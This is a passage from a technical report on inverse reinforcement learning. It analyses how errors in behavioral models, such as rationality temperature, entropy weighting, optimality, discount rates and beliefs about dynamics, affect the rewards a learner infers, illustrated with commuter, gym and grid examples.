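The result follows from the theorem above. The rule t must now preserve each reward's policy ordering, so t(R) differs from R only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number c, which can be different for each reward. Shaping and redistribution do not change the Boltzmann-rational policy, and multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on it as multiplying β by c. So g must be a Boltzmann model with cβ in place of β.

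For example, a learner that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2 infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which does not change the ranking. The error is harmless even if the temperature depends on what the person wants. Someone may choose more carefully when a lot depends on the journey than when little does, and the learner does not have to model this.

But β must be the same in every state. Suppose the commuter is alert at home, with β = 1, and tired at the interchange, with β = 0.1. After a missed change, this commuter takes the next train 73% of the time and the bus 27%. A learner that assumes β = 1 everywhere infers that the next train is better than the bus by 1, when the true difference is 10. It therefore ranks the connecting train, with the bus as a fallback, above the direct train, although their true returns are 4.4 and 5 respectively.

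In the maximum causal entropy model, likewise, the only harmless error is a wrong value of α, the weight on the bonus for randomness. If we multiply both the reward and α by a positive constant c, the soft values also scale by c and the policy stays the same. A wrong α therefore changes only the scale of the inferred reward. For example, if a commuter dislikes plans that are easy to get wrong more strongly than the learner assumes, the learner still recovers the right ordering, provided the commuter follows the entropy model with a larger α.

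Neither model tolerates the other, though here the damage can be very small. A Boltzmann learner that observes the entropy-maximizing commuter infers 5.12 for the direct train instead of 5, which is enough to change the ordering of policies. One policy is to take the connecting train and, after a missed change, take the next train 35% of the time and the bus otherwise. It returns 5.03, slightly more than the direct train, but the learner ranks it slightly below. A mistaken ranking of this kind can lower the return by at most 0.12, while the best and worst policies differ by 1.8. Under the exact results, this case and the habitual commuter both count as failures, so "tolerates nothing else" does not mean that every other error is serious.

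Skalse and Abate argue in the longer paper that the same should hold for many other models. An error in a model can be harmless only when the model's policies reveal more about the reward than the learner needs. Boltzmann and entropy policies both reveal the scale of the reward, which has no effect on the policy ordering, so being wrong about scale is harmless. Almost any continuous model will also reveal scale. If multiplying a reward by a positive number never changed the policy, we could shrink any reward toward zero and the policy would stay the same. By continuity, every reward would then lead to the same policy as a reward of zero.

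### Recovering only the optimal policies

Someone who only wants to act on the inferred reward may need only the optimal policies, not the whole ordering, and for that purpose the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. Skalse and Abate proved that it tolerates any g under which, for every reward, the person takes every action with positive probability and the actions taken most often in each state are exactly the optimal ones.

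A Boltzmann learner always treats the most frequent action as the best one. If those actions are optimal in every state, R_H and R* have the same optimal actions and so the same optimal policies. If they are not optimal in some state, the learner gets the best action there wrong. It does not matter how much more often the person takes the best action than the others. Skalse and Abate's proof also covers any other assumed model that meets the two requirements and can produce every policy that gives all actions positive probability.

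A commuter who picks the better option nine times in ten, whatever the stakes, is not Boltzmann-rational for any β, because a Boltzmann-rational person makes costly mistakes less often. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of log 9, or about 2.2, for both decisions, when the true differences are 1.2 at home and 10 at the interchange. It still recovers the best plan, which is to take the connecting train and then the next train if the change is missed. But it reverses the order of the other two plans, placing the connecting train with the bus 1.8 above the direct train when it is really 0.6 below.

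The habitual commuter fails even this weaker standard, since the direct train is the most frequent choice but the connecting train is the best one. With the rewards in the original table, the learner would still identify the best plan if the commuter acted from habit on up to about 35% of mornings. But the theorem requires success with every reward, and no fixed habit meets that requirement. Even if the commuter boards the direct train without thinking on only one morning in ten, the learner picks the wrong train as best whenever the commuter prefers the connecting train by less than about 0.22.

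Entropy-maximizing people do not always satisfy the requirements either. If the reward for the direct train is raised to 6.1, the connecting train is better by just 0.1. The entropy-maximizing commuter with α = 1 values places with several good options, which the interchange lacks, and so takes the direct train on about 51% of mornings. A Boltzmann learner therefore picks the wrong train.

If the learner assumes the entropy model instead, it still infers a reward with the right optimal policies when the person acts like an entropy maximizer for a reward that differs from their true one but has the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate could not find an intuitive description of such people and did not state the result as a theorem. They place the entropy model's robustness somewhere between those of the Boltzmann and optimality models when only the optimal policies need to be right. If the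 learner must rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann and entropy models each tolerate an error in only one parameter.

### Why the optimality model tolerates no error

A learner that assumes optimal behavior tolerates no error in that assumption under either standard. It cannot determine the whole policy ordering even when the assumption is correct, because rewards with different orderings can share the same optimal policies.

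If the learner needs only the optimal policies, the characterization implies that no error is harmless in the version of the model where the person gives every optimal action some probability. In this version, f(R) determines the optimal policies and depends on nothing else about R. A harmless g must satisfy g(R) = f(t(R)), where t keeps the optimal policies the same. Then f(t(R)) = f(R), so g = f.

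Suppose a commuter who prefers the connecting train takes it on 999 mornings and boards the direct train once by mistake. An optimal person never takes the worse of two trains, so a learner that strictly assumes the commuter is optimal must conclude that the trains are equally good. A practical algorithm would probably disregard the slip, but it would then be using a model of mistakes as well as the assumption of optimality.

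Allowing a small distance between the inferred and true rewards does not help. Skalse and Abate observe that there are finitely many sets of optimal actions but uncountably many policy orderings. Some rewards a positive distance apart must therefore share optimal policies, and for any ε below that distance, the model is not robust to any misspecification.

Two rewards that lead to the same optimal behavior can be far apart. In the one-state choice between train, bus and bicycle, one commuter has rewards of 1 for the train, just under 1 for the bus and −2 for the bicycle. Another has the same rewards with bus and bicycle swapped. Both always take the train, yet their rewards are almost 0.87 apart. In this environment, a learner that assumes optimality therefore cannot be ε-robust for any ε below about 0.87.

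### How far the reward may move

For tolerances above zero, the rule t can do more than shape, redistribute and rescale. It can also shift the reward, and Skalse and Abate calculate by how much. Their conference paper limits the Euclidean length of the shift to

‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin(ε/2)),

where c(R) is the canonical reward, the shortest one that differs from R by shaping and redistribution. This formula does not match the paper's own definition of the STARC distance, which is half the gap between the two standardized rewards. The proof leaves out the half. Skalse and Abate use the same halved distance in the longer paper, and the factor that fits it is sin(2 arcsin ε).

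The halved distance d equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two canonical rewards, so d ≤ ε means θ ≤ 2 arcsin ε. Without the factor of 1/2, the distance would be 2 sin(θ/2), and the limit on θ would be 2 arcsin(ε/2).

Now take the canonical reward as an arrow of length L and shift its tip by a shorter length x. The shift turns the arrow most when it is at right angles to the arrow's new direction, and then sin θ = x/L. The arrow therefore stays within the permitted angle, whatever the direction of the shift, as long as

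x ≤ L · sin(2 arcsin ε).

For small ε the correct factor is about 2ε, and the conference paper's is about ε. Its condition is therefore safe but too strict, because it excludes some errors that are within the tolerance. The corrected formula is exact for ε below 0.5. Values of 0.5 and above are of little interest because a learner could meet the tolerance by inferring that the person is indifferent to everything.

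In the one-state example, the true rewards of 3, 0 and 0 have the canonical form 2, −1, −1, which has a length of 2.45. A tolerance of 0.1 permits a shift of up to 0.49 under the corrected formula and up to 0.24 under the other. Raising the reward for the bus by 0.34 and lowering the reward for the bicycle by the same amount is a shift of 0.48 and gives a distance of 0.097, just inside the tolerance.

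With β = 1 and the true rewards, a Boltzmann-rational commuter takes the bus on 4.5% of mornings and the bicycle on another 4.5%. With the shifted rewards, the shares are 6.3% for the bus and 3.2% for the bicycle. The learner's error is still within 0.1 if the person's real habits differ from the model by that much. The permitted shift is proportional to ‖c(R)‖, so it is ten times smaller for a commuter whose rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0. Shaping does not increase the permitted shift, because it can make the listed rewards very large without changing the canonical ones.

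### Is a worst-case definition too strict?

A single pair of rewards is enough to break ε-robustness, even if the learner does well on all the others. One might object that we learn little about people from this, since their wants are not chosen to make the learner fail. For the habitual commuters, a habit on one morning in ten and a habit on every second morning both count as failures, although the first does much less damage.

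Skalse and Abate accept that the definition is worst-case, and think it appropriate when we do not want to assume anything about the true reward or about how the algorithm chooses among rewards that fit the data. For other situations, they state their definitions relative to a set of possible rewards, which can exclude contrived rewards or include only those that depend on certain features of the environment.

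The same device gives a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the true reward belongs to a set of likely rewards with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner chooses from this set whenever a reward in it fits the behavior. If f is ε-robust to g on the set, the inferred reward is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The set might consist of all rewards that are simple by some measure. The guarantee then requires that what people want is usually simple by that measure and that the learner prefers rewards that are simple by the same measure.

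Restricting the rewards can also remove tolerance to errors in the behavioral model. Suppose the learner knows every reward in the original table except the one for the direct train, and it assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2. If it could adjust every reward, it would double them all and recover the right ordering. Because it can adjust only the direct train's reward, it lowers that reward from 5 to 3.8 to match the 92% of mornings on which the commuter takes the connecting train. This wrongly ranks the direct train below the option of taking the connecting train with the bus as a fallback, which returns 4.4.

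In this example, restricting the rewards changes the problem significantly, although Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that such restrictions do not. Their 2024 theorem handles the case correctly because it requires the moved reward t(R) to belong to the restricted set, and the table with every reward doubled is not in that set.

One can also measure how often the learner fails, instead of requiring it to succeed on a whole set. Suppose commuters' preference for the connecting train over the direct one is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If they all board the direct train out of habit on one morning in ten, a Boltzmann learner picks the wrong train only for those whose preference is between 0 and 0.22, about 4% of the population. If they do so on half of all mornings, it picks the wrong train for everyone who prefers the connecting one, which is half of the population.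 This probabilistic version therefore separates the mild habit from the severe one, but the failure rates depend on the assumed distribution of preferences, and in most applications nobody knows the true one.

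## Why a small difference in behavior can mean a large difference in reward

An error in the behavioral model is harmless if the person acts exactly as the model predicts for someone who wants something slightly different. A researcher rarely knows whether this is so. At best, she knows that the model's predictions are close, for example that the predicted share of choices for each option is always within one percentage point of the actual share. Skalse and Abate found that, for the standard models, close predictions do not guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one.

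### Perturbations and separation

To make the question precise, we need a distance between policies as well as one between rewards. The simplest distance between two policies is the Euclidean distance between their lists of action probabilities. If a commuter takes the train, the bus and the bicycle on 50%, 30% and 20% of mornings, and the model predicts 51%, 30% and 19%, the distance is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014.

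A behavioral model g is a δ-perturbation of f if the two models differ but their policies are within δ of each other for every reward. The model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation whose policies f can also produce. Skalse and Abate consider this property desirable because it covers every error that always has a small effect on behavior, whatever the cause. They add that it is relevant to sampling error, because a learner that watches someone for a limited time sees only an approximation of their policy.

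The property depends only on f and holds exactly when f is ε/δ-separating, meaning that any two rewards more than ε apart give policies more than δ apart.

Suppose f is separating and g is a δ-perturbation of it. The person's true reward is R*, and the learner infers some R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*). Because g(R*) is within δ of f(R*), f(R_H) is also within δ of f(R*). Separation then implies that R_H is within ε of R*. It also implies that two rewards with the same policy under f are within ε of each other. The other conditions for ε-robustness hold by the definition of a perturbation.

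Now suppose f is not separating. Then some R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart although their policies are at most δ apart. Let g swap their policies, so that g(R₁) = f(R₂) and g(R₂) = f(R₁), and agree with f on every other reward. The swap moves no policy by more than δ, so g is a δ-perturbation. But a person who wants R₁ now acts as f predicts for R₂, so the learner can infer R₂, which is more than ε from R₁, and f is not ε-robust to g. If R₁ and R₂ have the same policy under f, the swap changes nothing, but then the learner can confuse two distant rewards even when its model is correct, so f is not ε-robust to anything.

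A separating model f gives similar policies *only* to similar rewards, which is a requirement on the inverse of f. This property is easy to confuse with continuity, which means that similar rewards get similar policies.

### A commuter who barely cares

Skalse and Abate prove that under the STARC distance no continuous behavioral model is ε/δ-separating, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. The largest possible STARC distance is 1, so when a continuous model predicts similar behavior for two rewards, that does not guarantee that the rewards are close. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

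In the one-state choice between train, bus and bicycle, a commuter with almost no preference might have rewards of 0.01 for the train and −0.005 for each of the others. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational commuter takes the train on 33.7% of mornings and each alternative on 33.2%. If we reverse the preferences, the train's share falls to 33.0% and the others rise to 33.5%. The two policies are only 0.008 apart, but the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1. If the commuter's actual train use differs from the model's prediction by two thirds of a percentage point, the learner can therefore conclude that the commuter's favorite option is their least favorite.

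The general proof follows the same pattern. Take any reward R under which some policies are better than others, and any positive number k. The STARC distance between kR and −kR is 1 for every k, because this distance ignores scale. The Euclidean distance between them is 2k‖R‖, which goes to zero as k does, so a continuous model must give them nearly the same policy when k is small.

Sampling error alone can cause the reversal. We would need to watch this commuter for about 80,000 mornings, or more than two centuries, for the observed share of train journeys to lie two standard errors above one third.

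A discontinuous model can avoid the problem. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the better one nine times in ten, however small the difference in reward, and chooses at random when the two are exactly equal. Opposite preferences then produce very different policies, so a small error in the predicted choice frequencies doesn't change which option we infer the person prefers. But it is hard to believe that anyone would choose the better option as reliably when the difference in reward is one millionth as when it is ten.

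In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate note that a similar result holds for every distance that is both sound and complete, not just the STARC distance. The limit of 1 is then replaced by the smallest distance between two opposite rewards. Any such distance measures regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, so a complete reversal of the reward is equally bad whether the gap is large or tiny.

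In the example, a machine that sends the commuter by bus instead of train reduces the commuter's reward by 0.015 each morning. This is a good reason to ignore the case if the units of reward are meaningful, but the learner only knows the units if it knows β. A commuter with rewards of 10, −5 and −5 and a β of 0.001 has the same habits as the one above. This commuter may care a great deal and choose very badly, and the learner can't rule that out from behavior alone.

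Being nearly indifferent about a single decision is much less of a problem. In the original commuter environment, suppose the direct train is worth 6.21 and the connecting train 6.2, but a small error in the predicted shares leads the learner to infer 6.19 for the direct train. The learner then ranks the two trains in the wrong order. The STARC distance is still only about 0.001, because the learner correctly infers that the bus is worse than the next train by 10, which is much larger than the error of 0.02. Choosing the connecting train loses 0.01, compared with a difference of 1.81 between the best plan, worth 6.21, and the worst, worth 4.4. The distance can approach 1 in this way only if the person is nearly indifferent about everything.

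### Why it does not help to fix the size of the reward

Skalse and Abate concede that the example is not very worrying by itself, because few people have a reward close to zero and a sensible algorithm is unlikely to infer one. The natural response is to exclude such rewards by setting a minimum Euclidean length or by rescaling every reward to the same length.

Their theorem also covers this response. It requires only that the set of possible rewards includes every reward of some fixed length c, and c can be as large as we like. The proof adds the same potential-shaping term to both kR and −kR, large enough to bring each to length c. Shaping does not change how a reward orders policies, so the two rewards still order them in opposite ways. The distance between the rewards also stays the same, because the same term is added to both.

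In the one-state example, shaping adds the same constant to every option. If we add about 5.77, the rewards become 5.783, 5.768 and 5.768, and the reversed rewards become 5.763, 5.778 and 5.778. Both reward vectors now have length 10, but nearly all of that length comes from the added constant, which doesn't affect any choice, so the commuter is as indifferent as before.

The lengths are equal only if the original reward R is orthogonal to every reward that leaves all policies tied. Adding the shaping term to kR and to −kR then gives two rewards of the same length, by Pythagoras' theorem. Such an R always exists because the rewards that leave all policies tied form a proper subspace.

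In the fixed-length version of the theorem, the person whom the learner might misread is still someone who hardly cares about anything, but their reward is written with larger numbers. The usual way of normalizing a reward fails to exclude this person because it measures the length of the reward itself instead of the length of the canonical reward, which is the one that matters.

### What does help

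Requiring the canonical reward to have a minimum length restores a guarantee if the person also takes every action reasonably often. The following bound is original to this report and does not come from Skalse and Abate.

Take a Boltzmann model with one state and two rewards R₁ and R₂, whose policies π₁ and π₂ are at most δ apart. Let p be the smallest probability that either policy gives to any action. With only one state, the canonical reward c(R) is the reward minus its mean. Assume that the shorter of c(R₁) and c(R₂) has positive length m.

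Boltzmann rationality means that log π(a) equals βR(a) minus a constant that is the same for every action. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, so βc(R) is log π with its mean subtracted. Subtracting the mean never increases the length of a list, and therefore

‖c(R₁) − c(R₂)‖ ≤ (1/β) ‖log π₁ − log π₂‖

The logarithm has slope 1/x, which is at most 1/p when both probabilities are at least p. The difference in log-probabilities is thus at most 1/p times the difference in probabilities:

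‖c(R₁) − c(R₂)‖ ≤ δ/(βp)

Finally, the STARC distance rescales both canonical rewards to length 1. If both have length at least m, rescaling multiplies the gap between them by at most 1/m. With the factor of one half in the definition, this gives

d(R₁, R₂) ≤ δ/(2βpm)

With β = 1, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a margin of m = 1 limits the distance to 0.1. A margin of m = 0.05 raises the limit to 2, which is useless because no distance exceeds 1.

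Three pairs of rewards illustrate the bound for policies at most 0.01 apart. In the middle row, the commuter's rewards are 3, 0 and 0, and a perturbation raises the share of bus from 4.5% to 5.2% and lowers the share of bicycle from 4.5% to 3.8%.

| True rewards (train, bus, bicycle) | Inferred rewards | p | m | Bound | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, −0.005, −0.005 | −0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.012 | 1.01 | 1 |
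| 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0.15, −0.17 | 0.038 | 2.45 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 10, 0, 5 | 0.00005 | 7.07 | about 15 | 0.5 |

In the first row the bound exceeds the true distance by 1%, so we can't tighten it much for people who are nearly indifferent.

The failure in the last row comes from strong preferences rather than indifference. This commuter takes the train on more than 99% of mornings, so the order of the other two options shows up only in very rare choices, and a tiny change in the policy can hide it. Multiplying the rewards by a large number would make this worse, because a Boltzmann-rational person with very large rewards behaves almost optimally and hardly ever takes a worse option. The learner does best with people who care enough to show a preference but still choose the alternatives now and then. If we measured the distance between policies by log-probabilities instead, the bound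 would no longer depend on p, but it would still depend on m.

An observer can use the bound without knowing β. Since βc(R) is the mean-subtracted log-probability, βm depends only on the policies, and the observer can estimate both βm and p from the person's choices. The quantity δ is harder to estimate because it measures how far the person departs from the model, which the observer cannot determine from the choices alone.

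A version of the bound also holds with several states. We replace each reward by (1/β) log(π(a | s)/max π(a′ | s)), which produces the same Boltzmann-rational policy and so has the same canonical form. The earlier steps then give the earlier bound multiplied by at most √|S|(1 + √|A|), which is about 4.2 for the commuter's three states and two actions.

In an appendix to the longer paper, Skalse and Abate consider whether assumptions about the true reward would weaken their negative results. They conclude that most of the results would still hold. The only exception they name is the theorem on continuous models, because its counterexample lies close to the zero reward. The bound above quantifies this exception. It also shows which assumption to make, since requiring a minimum length for the reward as a whole does not work.

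Another result in the same appendix seems to point the other way. Suppose f is ε-robust to g on a restricted set of rewards, and f never gives the same policy to any two rewards more than 2ε apart. Then, on the set of all rewards, f is 2ε-robust to a model that agrees with g inside the restricted set and with f outside it. Skalse and Abate infer that restricting the rewards changes little about which errors are harmless.

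The two findings are compatible. Robustness to perturbation requires success against every nearby model, including those that are wrong only for nearly indifferent people. Excluding these people rules out those models, but the harm remains if such people exist. A minimum margin is therefore an assumption about the population, and it needs justification in each case.

### A bias placed exactly on the data

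Hong and colleagues found another way that a small error in the model of behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They consider continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, and a finite set of observations. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true probability/predicted probability) over the person's actual choices. They take the largest divergence over all states and all rewards to make the result as strong as possible.

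Hong and colleagues also rule out errors that arise only because the person happened to act unusually while being observed. They require every observed action to be the single most likely one for someone with the true reward. Even so, for any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behavior is as close to the model as we like but whose reward is far from the inferred one.

The construction starts from the learner's estimate θ̃, which depends only on the data and the assumed model. We then choose a true parameter θ* far from θ̃. People with any other parameter behave exactly as the model predicts. People with θ* do too, except in a narrow interval around each observed action, where we raise the probability density to the highest value the model allows before normalization. If there are n observations and each interval has width w, the intervals have a total length of at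 most nw. The divergence between the model and actual behavior shrinks in proportion to this length, so we can make it as small as we like by narrowing the intervals. The observed actions are then the most likely ones for someone with θ*, but the learner still infers θ̃ because the data and the assumed model haven't changed.

As stated, the theorem gives a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between two parameters, which is slightly too strong. If θ lies between 0 and 1, that bound is 0.5. But if the learner infers 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most 0.25. The construction still produces a large error, about half the width of the parameter range.

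One worked example has a single state and actions between 0 and 1. The reward is r(a; θ) = a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), which favors low actions when θ is near 0 and high actions when θ is near 1. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality. The person follows this model too, unless θ is below 0.001, in which case the density is a billion times higher in a tiny interval around one action, a₁. The learner observes only a₁, once. If a₁ is just below 1, the learner infers that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0, which is nearly the largest error possible.

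If a₁ is 0.99 and the divergence can be at most 0.01, the interval must be less than a trillionth wide, and the person picks an action inside it only about once in 2,000 choices. The action at the center is the most likely only in the sense that the probability density peaks there. Out of 10,000 choices, about five would fall in the interval and the rest would look like those of someone who prefers low actions, so the learner would still infer a θ near 0.

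Hong and colleagues consider the scenario unlikely in practice for much the same reasons. The person would have to be biased toward exactly the actions that end up in the dataset. Those actions may also be unrepresentative of the person's behavior, since almost identical actions just outside the interval are far less likely. The paper's positive result, a bound on the error, averages over datasets that the person produces and relies on an assumption that such spikes violate.

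The construction also depends on continuous actions, because a probability density can have a very tall spike that contains almost no probability. If someone has only three ways to get to work and takes the bicycle on 4.5% of mornings, their behavior would have to change a great deal for the bicycle to become their most likely choice.

The result on continuous models is harder to dismiss than Hong and colleagues' spikes because it holds even with a handful of discrete actions and unlimited data. It is also weaker, because requiring a minimum margin and limiting how rare any action can be are enough to rule it out. Those conditions would not rule out the spikes, which do not depend on the person being indifferent, but more data usually would.

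The same difficulty arises in Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over hypotheses and updates it on the data. According to Hong and colleagues, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) showed that two similar models can lead to completely opposite conclusions, while Sprungk (2020) found inference stable under a different measure of the distance between models. Reward inference likewise looks stable or unstable depending on which differences in behavior we count as small.

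## Wrong assumptions about discounting and about how the world works

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about β and still rank all policies correctly. But the model also needs a discount rate γ and transition dynamics τ, and both are hard to determine. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely. A person's beliefs about the effects of their actions are no easier to observe.

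They prove one theorem about each input:

1. *Discounting.* Take any behavioral model whose policies stay the same under potential shaping at the model's own discount rate. A learner that assumes γ₁ is not ε-robust to a person who discounts at γ₂, for any γ₂ ≠ γ₁ and any ε below 0.5.
2. *Dynamics.* Take any behavioral model whose policies stay the same under S′-redistribution with the model's own dynamics. A learner that assumes τ₁ is not ε-robust to a person who acts on τ₂, for any τ₂ ≠ τ₁ and any ε below 0.5.

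The optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models all meet both conditions. Any mismatch is enough, however small, such as assuming a discount rate of 0.95 when the true rate is 0.9501. The discounting theorem also requires at least one state where the choice of action affects the next state. Without one, there is never a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal.

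A guarantee no better than 0.5 is useless, since a learner that always infers indifference already meets it.

### A direct route and a detour

Skalse and Abate explain the discounting theorem with an environment of three states. From the start, a person can go straight to the end or go through a midpoint first. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, while the detour gives 0 on its first leg and 1.2 on its second. The detour is then worth 1.14 at a discount rate of 0.95 and 1.08 at 0.9, so it is the better choice at both rates.

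We can apply potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.95, using a potential of x at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere. This adds 0.95x to the reward for the first leg and subtracts x from the reward for the second.

| Reward | Direct route | First leg | Second leg | Detour at 0.95 | Detour at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| x = 100 | 1 | 95 | −98.8 | 1.14 | 6.08 |
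| x = −100 | 1 | −95 | 101.2 | 1.14 | −3.92 |

Someone who discounts at 0.95 behaves identically under all three rewards, taking the detour 53.5% of the time when β = 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the detour is much better than the direct route when x is 100 and much worse when x is −100. Because the person has only one real choice and the better option differs between these two rewards, the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The STARC distance between them at 0.9 is 1.

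### Where the 0.5 comes from

Three discount rates are involved: the one the learner assumes, the one the person uses, and the one we use to compute the distance. The first two differ, so the third must differ from at least one of them.

Suppose it differs from the person's rate. The person discounts at 0.95 and we compute the distance at 0.9. Call the rewards with x = 100 and x = −100 R₊ and R₋. A person with either reward behaves in the same way, so the learner infers the same R_H for both. By the triangle inequality,

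1 = d(R₊, R₋) ≤ d(R₊, R_H) + d(R_H, R₋)

and R_H is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

Suppose instead that the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.95 but we compute the distance at 0.9. The learner then could not distinguish R₊ from R₋ even if its assumption were correct, which breaks the second condition of ε-robustness for every ε below 1.

An error of 0.5 can occur when the person seems indifferent. If the direct route has reward 0 and the detour's two legs have rewards 95 and −100, the detour is worth 0 at the person's rate of 0.95, so the person chooses at random. A learner that assumes 0.9 infers indifference, although the detour is worth 5 at that rate. The error can reach 1 when a person with reward R₋ slightly favors the detour. The same learner then infers a reward under which the detour is better at 0.9, but under R₋ the direct route is better at that rate.

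### How much reward has to move

The examples with x = 100 involve rewards near 100 that almost cancel. To see how the damage depends on their size, split the shaping term for the old rate γ₁ into one for the new rate γ₃ and a remainder:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₃Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₃)Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is ordinary shaping at γ₃ and does not change the ranking of policies. The remainder acts as a real reward equal to the potential times the difference between the discount rates, which is 100 × 0.05 = 5 in the example.

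A small shift is sometimes enough to flip the choice. At a discount factor of 0.9, the original detour is better by only 0.08, so any x below −1.6 reverses the choice. If we compute the distance at 0.949 instead, the gap between the discount factors is 0.001 and x must be below about −139. The theorem holds for arbitrarily small gaps because it places no limit on x.

Limiting the size of rewards therefore helps. If no reward in the example may exceed 2 in size, the second leg can rise from 1.2 to at most 2, so x can fall only to −0.8, where the detour is still worth 1.04 at a discount rate of 0.9. The limit constrains shaping less in longer tasks, because shaping can pass reward along a chain of states. If all rewards lie between −B and B before and after shaping, the potential can still reach 2B/(1 − γ₁), or 40B at a discount rate of 0.95.

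Knowing that most rewards are zero can help more. If the first leg's reward is known to be 0, then x must be 0 and no shift is possible. Suppose the direct route's reward is also known to be 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9, when the person's is 0.95, then infers a reward of 1.27 for the second leg instead of 1.2, an error proportional to the mismatch.

Even this knowledge does not restore ε-robustness. With a true second leg of 1.08, the detour is worth 1.026 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.972 at 0.9. The learner infers that the detour is better, but the true reward favors the direct route at 0.9, so the distance is again 1. Following the learner's advice reduces the value by only 0.028, a small loss like that of the commuter who barely cares.

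Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, but they say this is not straightforward because the restricted set has to contain the person's true reward.

### People who do not discount exponentially

So far the learner has correctly assumed exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Behavioral scientists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives that reward a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., so the first step of delay lowers the weight the most.

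*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what a learner can infer about such people, and illustrates the difficulty with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home at any point 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy and then exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

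"Optimal" therefore has no single meaning here, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent. A *resolute* agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start. A *naïve* agent takes the first step of whatever plan looks best now, without noticing that it may later abandon the plan. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account. Each has a Boltzmann version, based on the values of actions as that agent calculates them. These are the choices at the gym, with β = 1 for the two right-hand columns:

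| Agent | Choice without noise | Buys | Exercises after buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys and exercises | 73% | 88% |
| Naïve | Buys, then goes home | 73% | 27% |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 27% | 27% |

The 88% figure is calculated with the negative reward for exercising multiplied by 1/2, its weight when viewed from the start. The published formula for the resolute agent's values omits this weight, but without it the agent would go home.

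Suppose a learner that assumes exponential discounting observes the naïve agent and is told that β is 1 and that going home has a reward of 0. From the 27% it infers that exercising is worth 1 less than going home. Under these inferred rewards, the best action after buying is to go home, for a reward of 0. The learner can then explain the frequent purchases only by giving the purchase itself a reward of 1, when the true reward is −1. For every value of γ, it infers that the person likes buying memberships and dislikes using them. It recommends buying and going home, which is the worst of the three plans when judged from the start. The error doesn't depend on large rewards that nearly cancel, so limiting the size of the rewards would not prevent it.

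Skalse and Abate leave this kind of mismatch to future work and study what a learner can infer when its model is correct. For the naïve and sophisticated Boltzmann agents, they prove that behavior determines the reward up to a generalized form of potential shaping, which lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Unlike ordinary shaping, this form has no simple formula, so one has to compute the new reward backwards from the end of the episode. They do not give an exact result for the resolute agent, whose choice in a state can depend on when it arrives there. These results all apply to environments that always end within a limited number of steps, because an infinite sum of hyperbolic weights diverges.

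They also prove that a learner often cannot use the inferred reward with a different discount function. If the two functions give different relative weights to the first step of delay, then in almost any environment every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behavior under the first function but different behavior under the second. The same holds for optimal policies under exponential discounting. With k = 1, a one-step delay halves a reward's weight, so behavior does not determine the optimal policy for any γ other than 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the weights first differ at the second step (1/3 against 1/4), and the problem still arises in some environments. The results apply to all three kinds of agent and to other discount functions, such as one that ignores everything after a fixed number of steps.

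In the three-state example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 halves the reward on the second leg, so we can add 0.5x to the first leg and subtract x from the second without changing their behavior. With an exponential discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 1.08 − 0.4x after this change, so any x above 0.2 is enough to make the direct route better.

### Wrong beliefs about the environment

A mismatch in dynamics can arise because either the learner or the person misunderstands the environment. A commuter who thinks a connection works four times in five will plan accordingly, even if it really works half the time. The dynamics theorem applies even if τ₁ and τ₂ differ for only one action in one state. Under stronger assumptions, Hong and colleagues bound the error for short-sighted people and for people with false beliefs about the dynamics.

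S′-redistribution plays the same role here that potential shaping played before. Suppose we add 0.2y to the reward for making the connection and subtract 0.8y from the reward for missing it. If the connection works 80% of the time, the average change in reward is zero. If it works 79% of the time, it is 0.79 × 0.2y − 0.21 × 0.8y = −0.01y. The size of the error is again the mismatch (0.01) times the amount of reward moved (y).

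Skalse and Abate give an example on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that someone who leaves on one side reappears on the other. In one version, every move goes where the agent intends. In the slippery version, an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work in the same way. The following two rewards are the same on slippery ground and opposite on firm ground:

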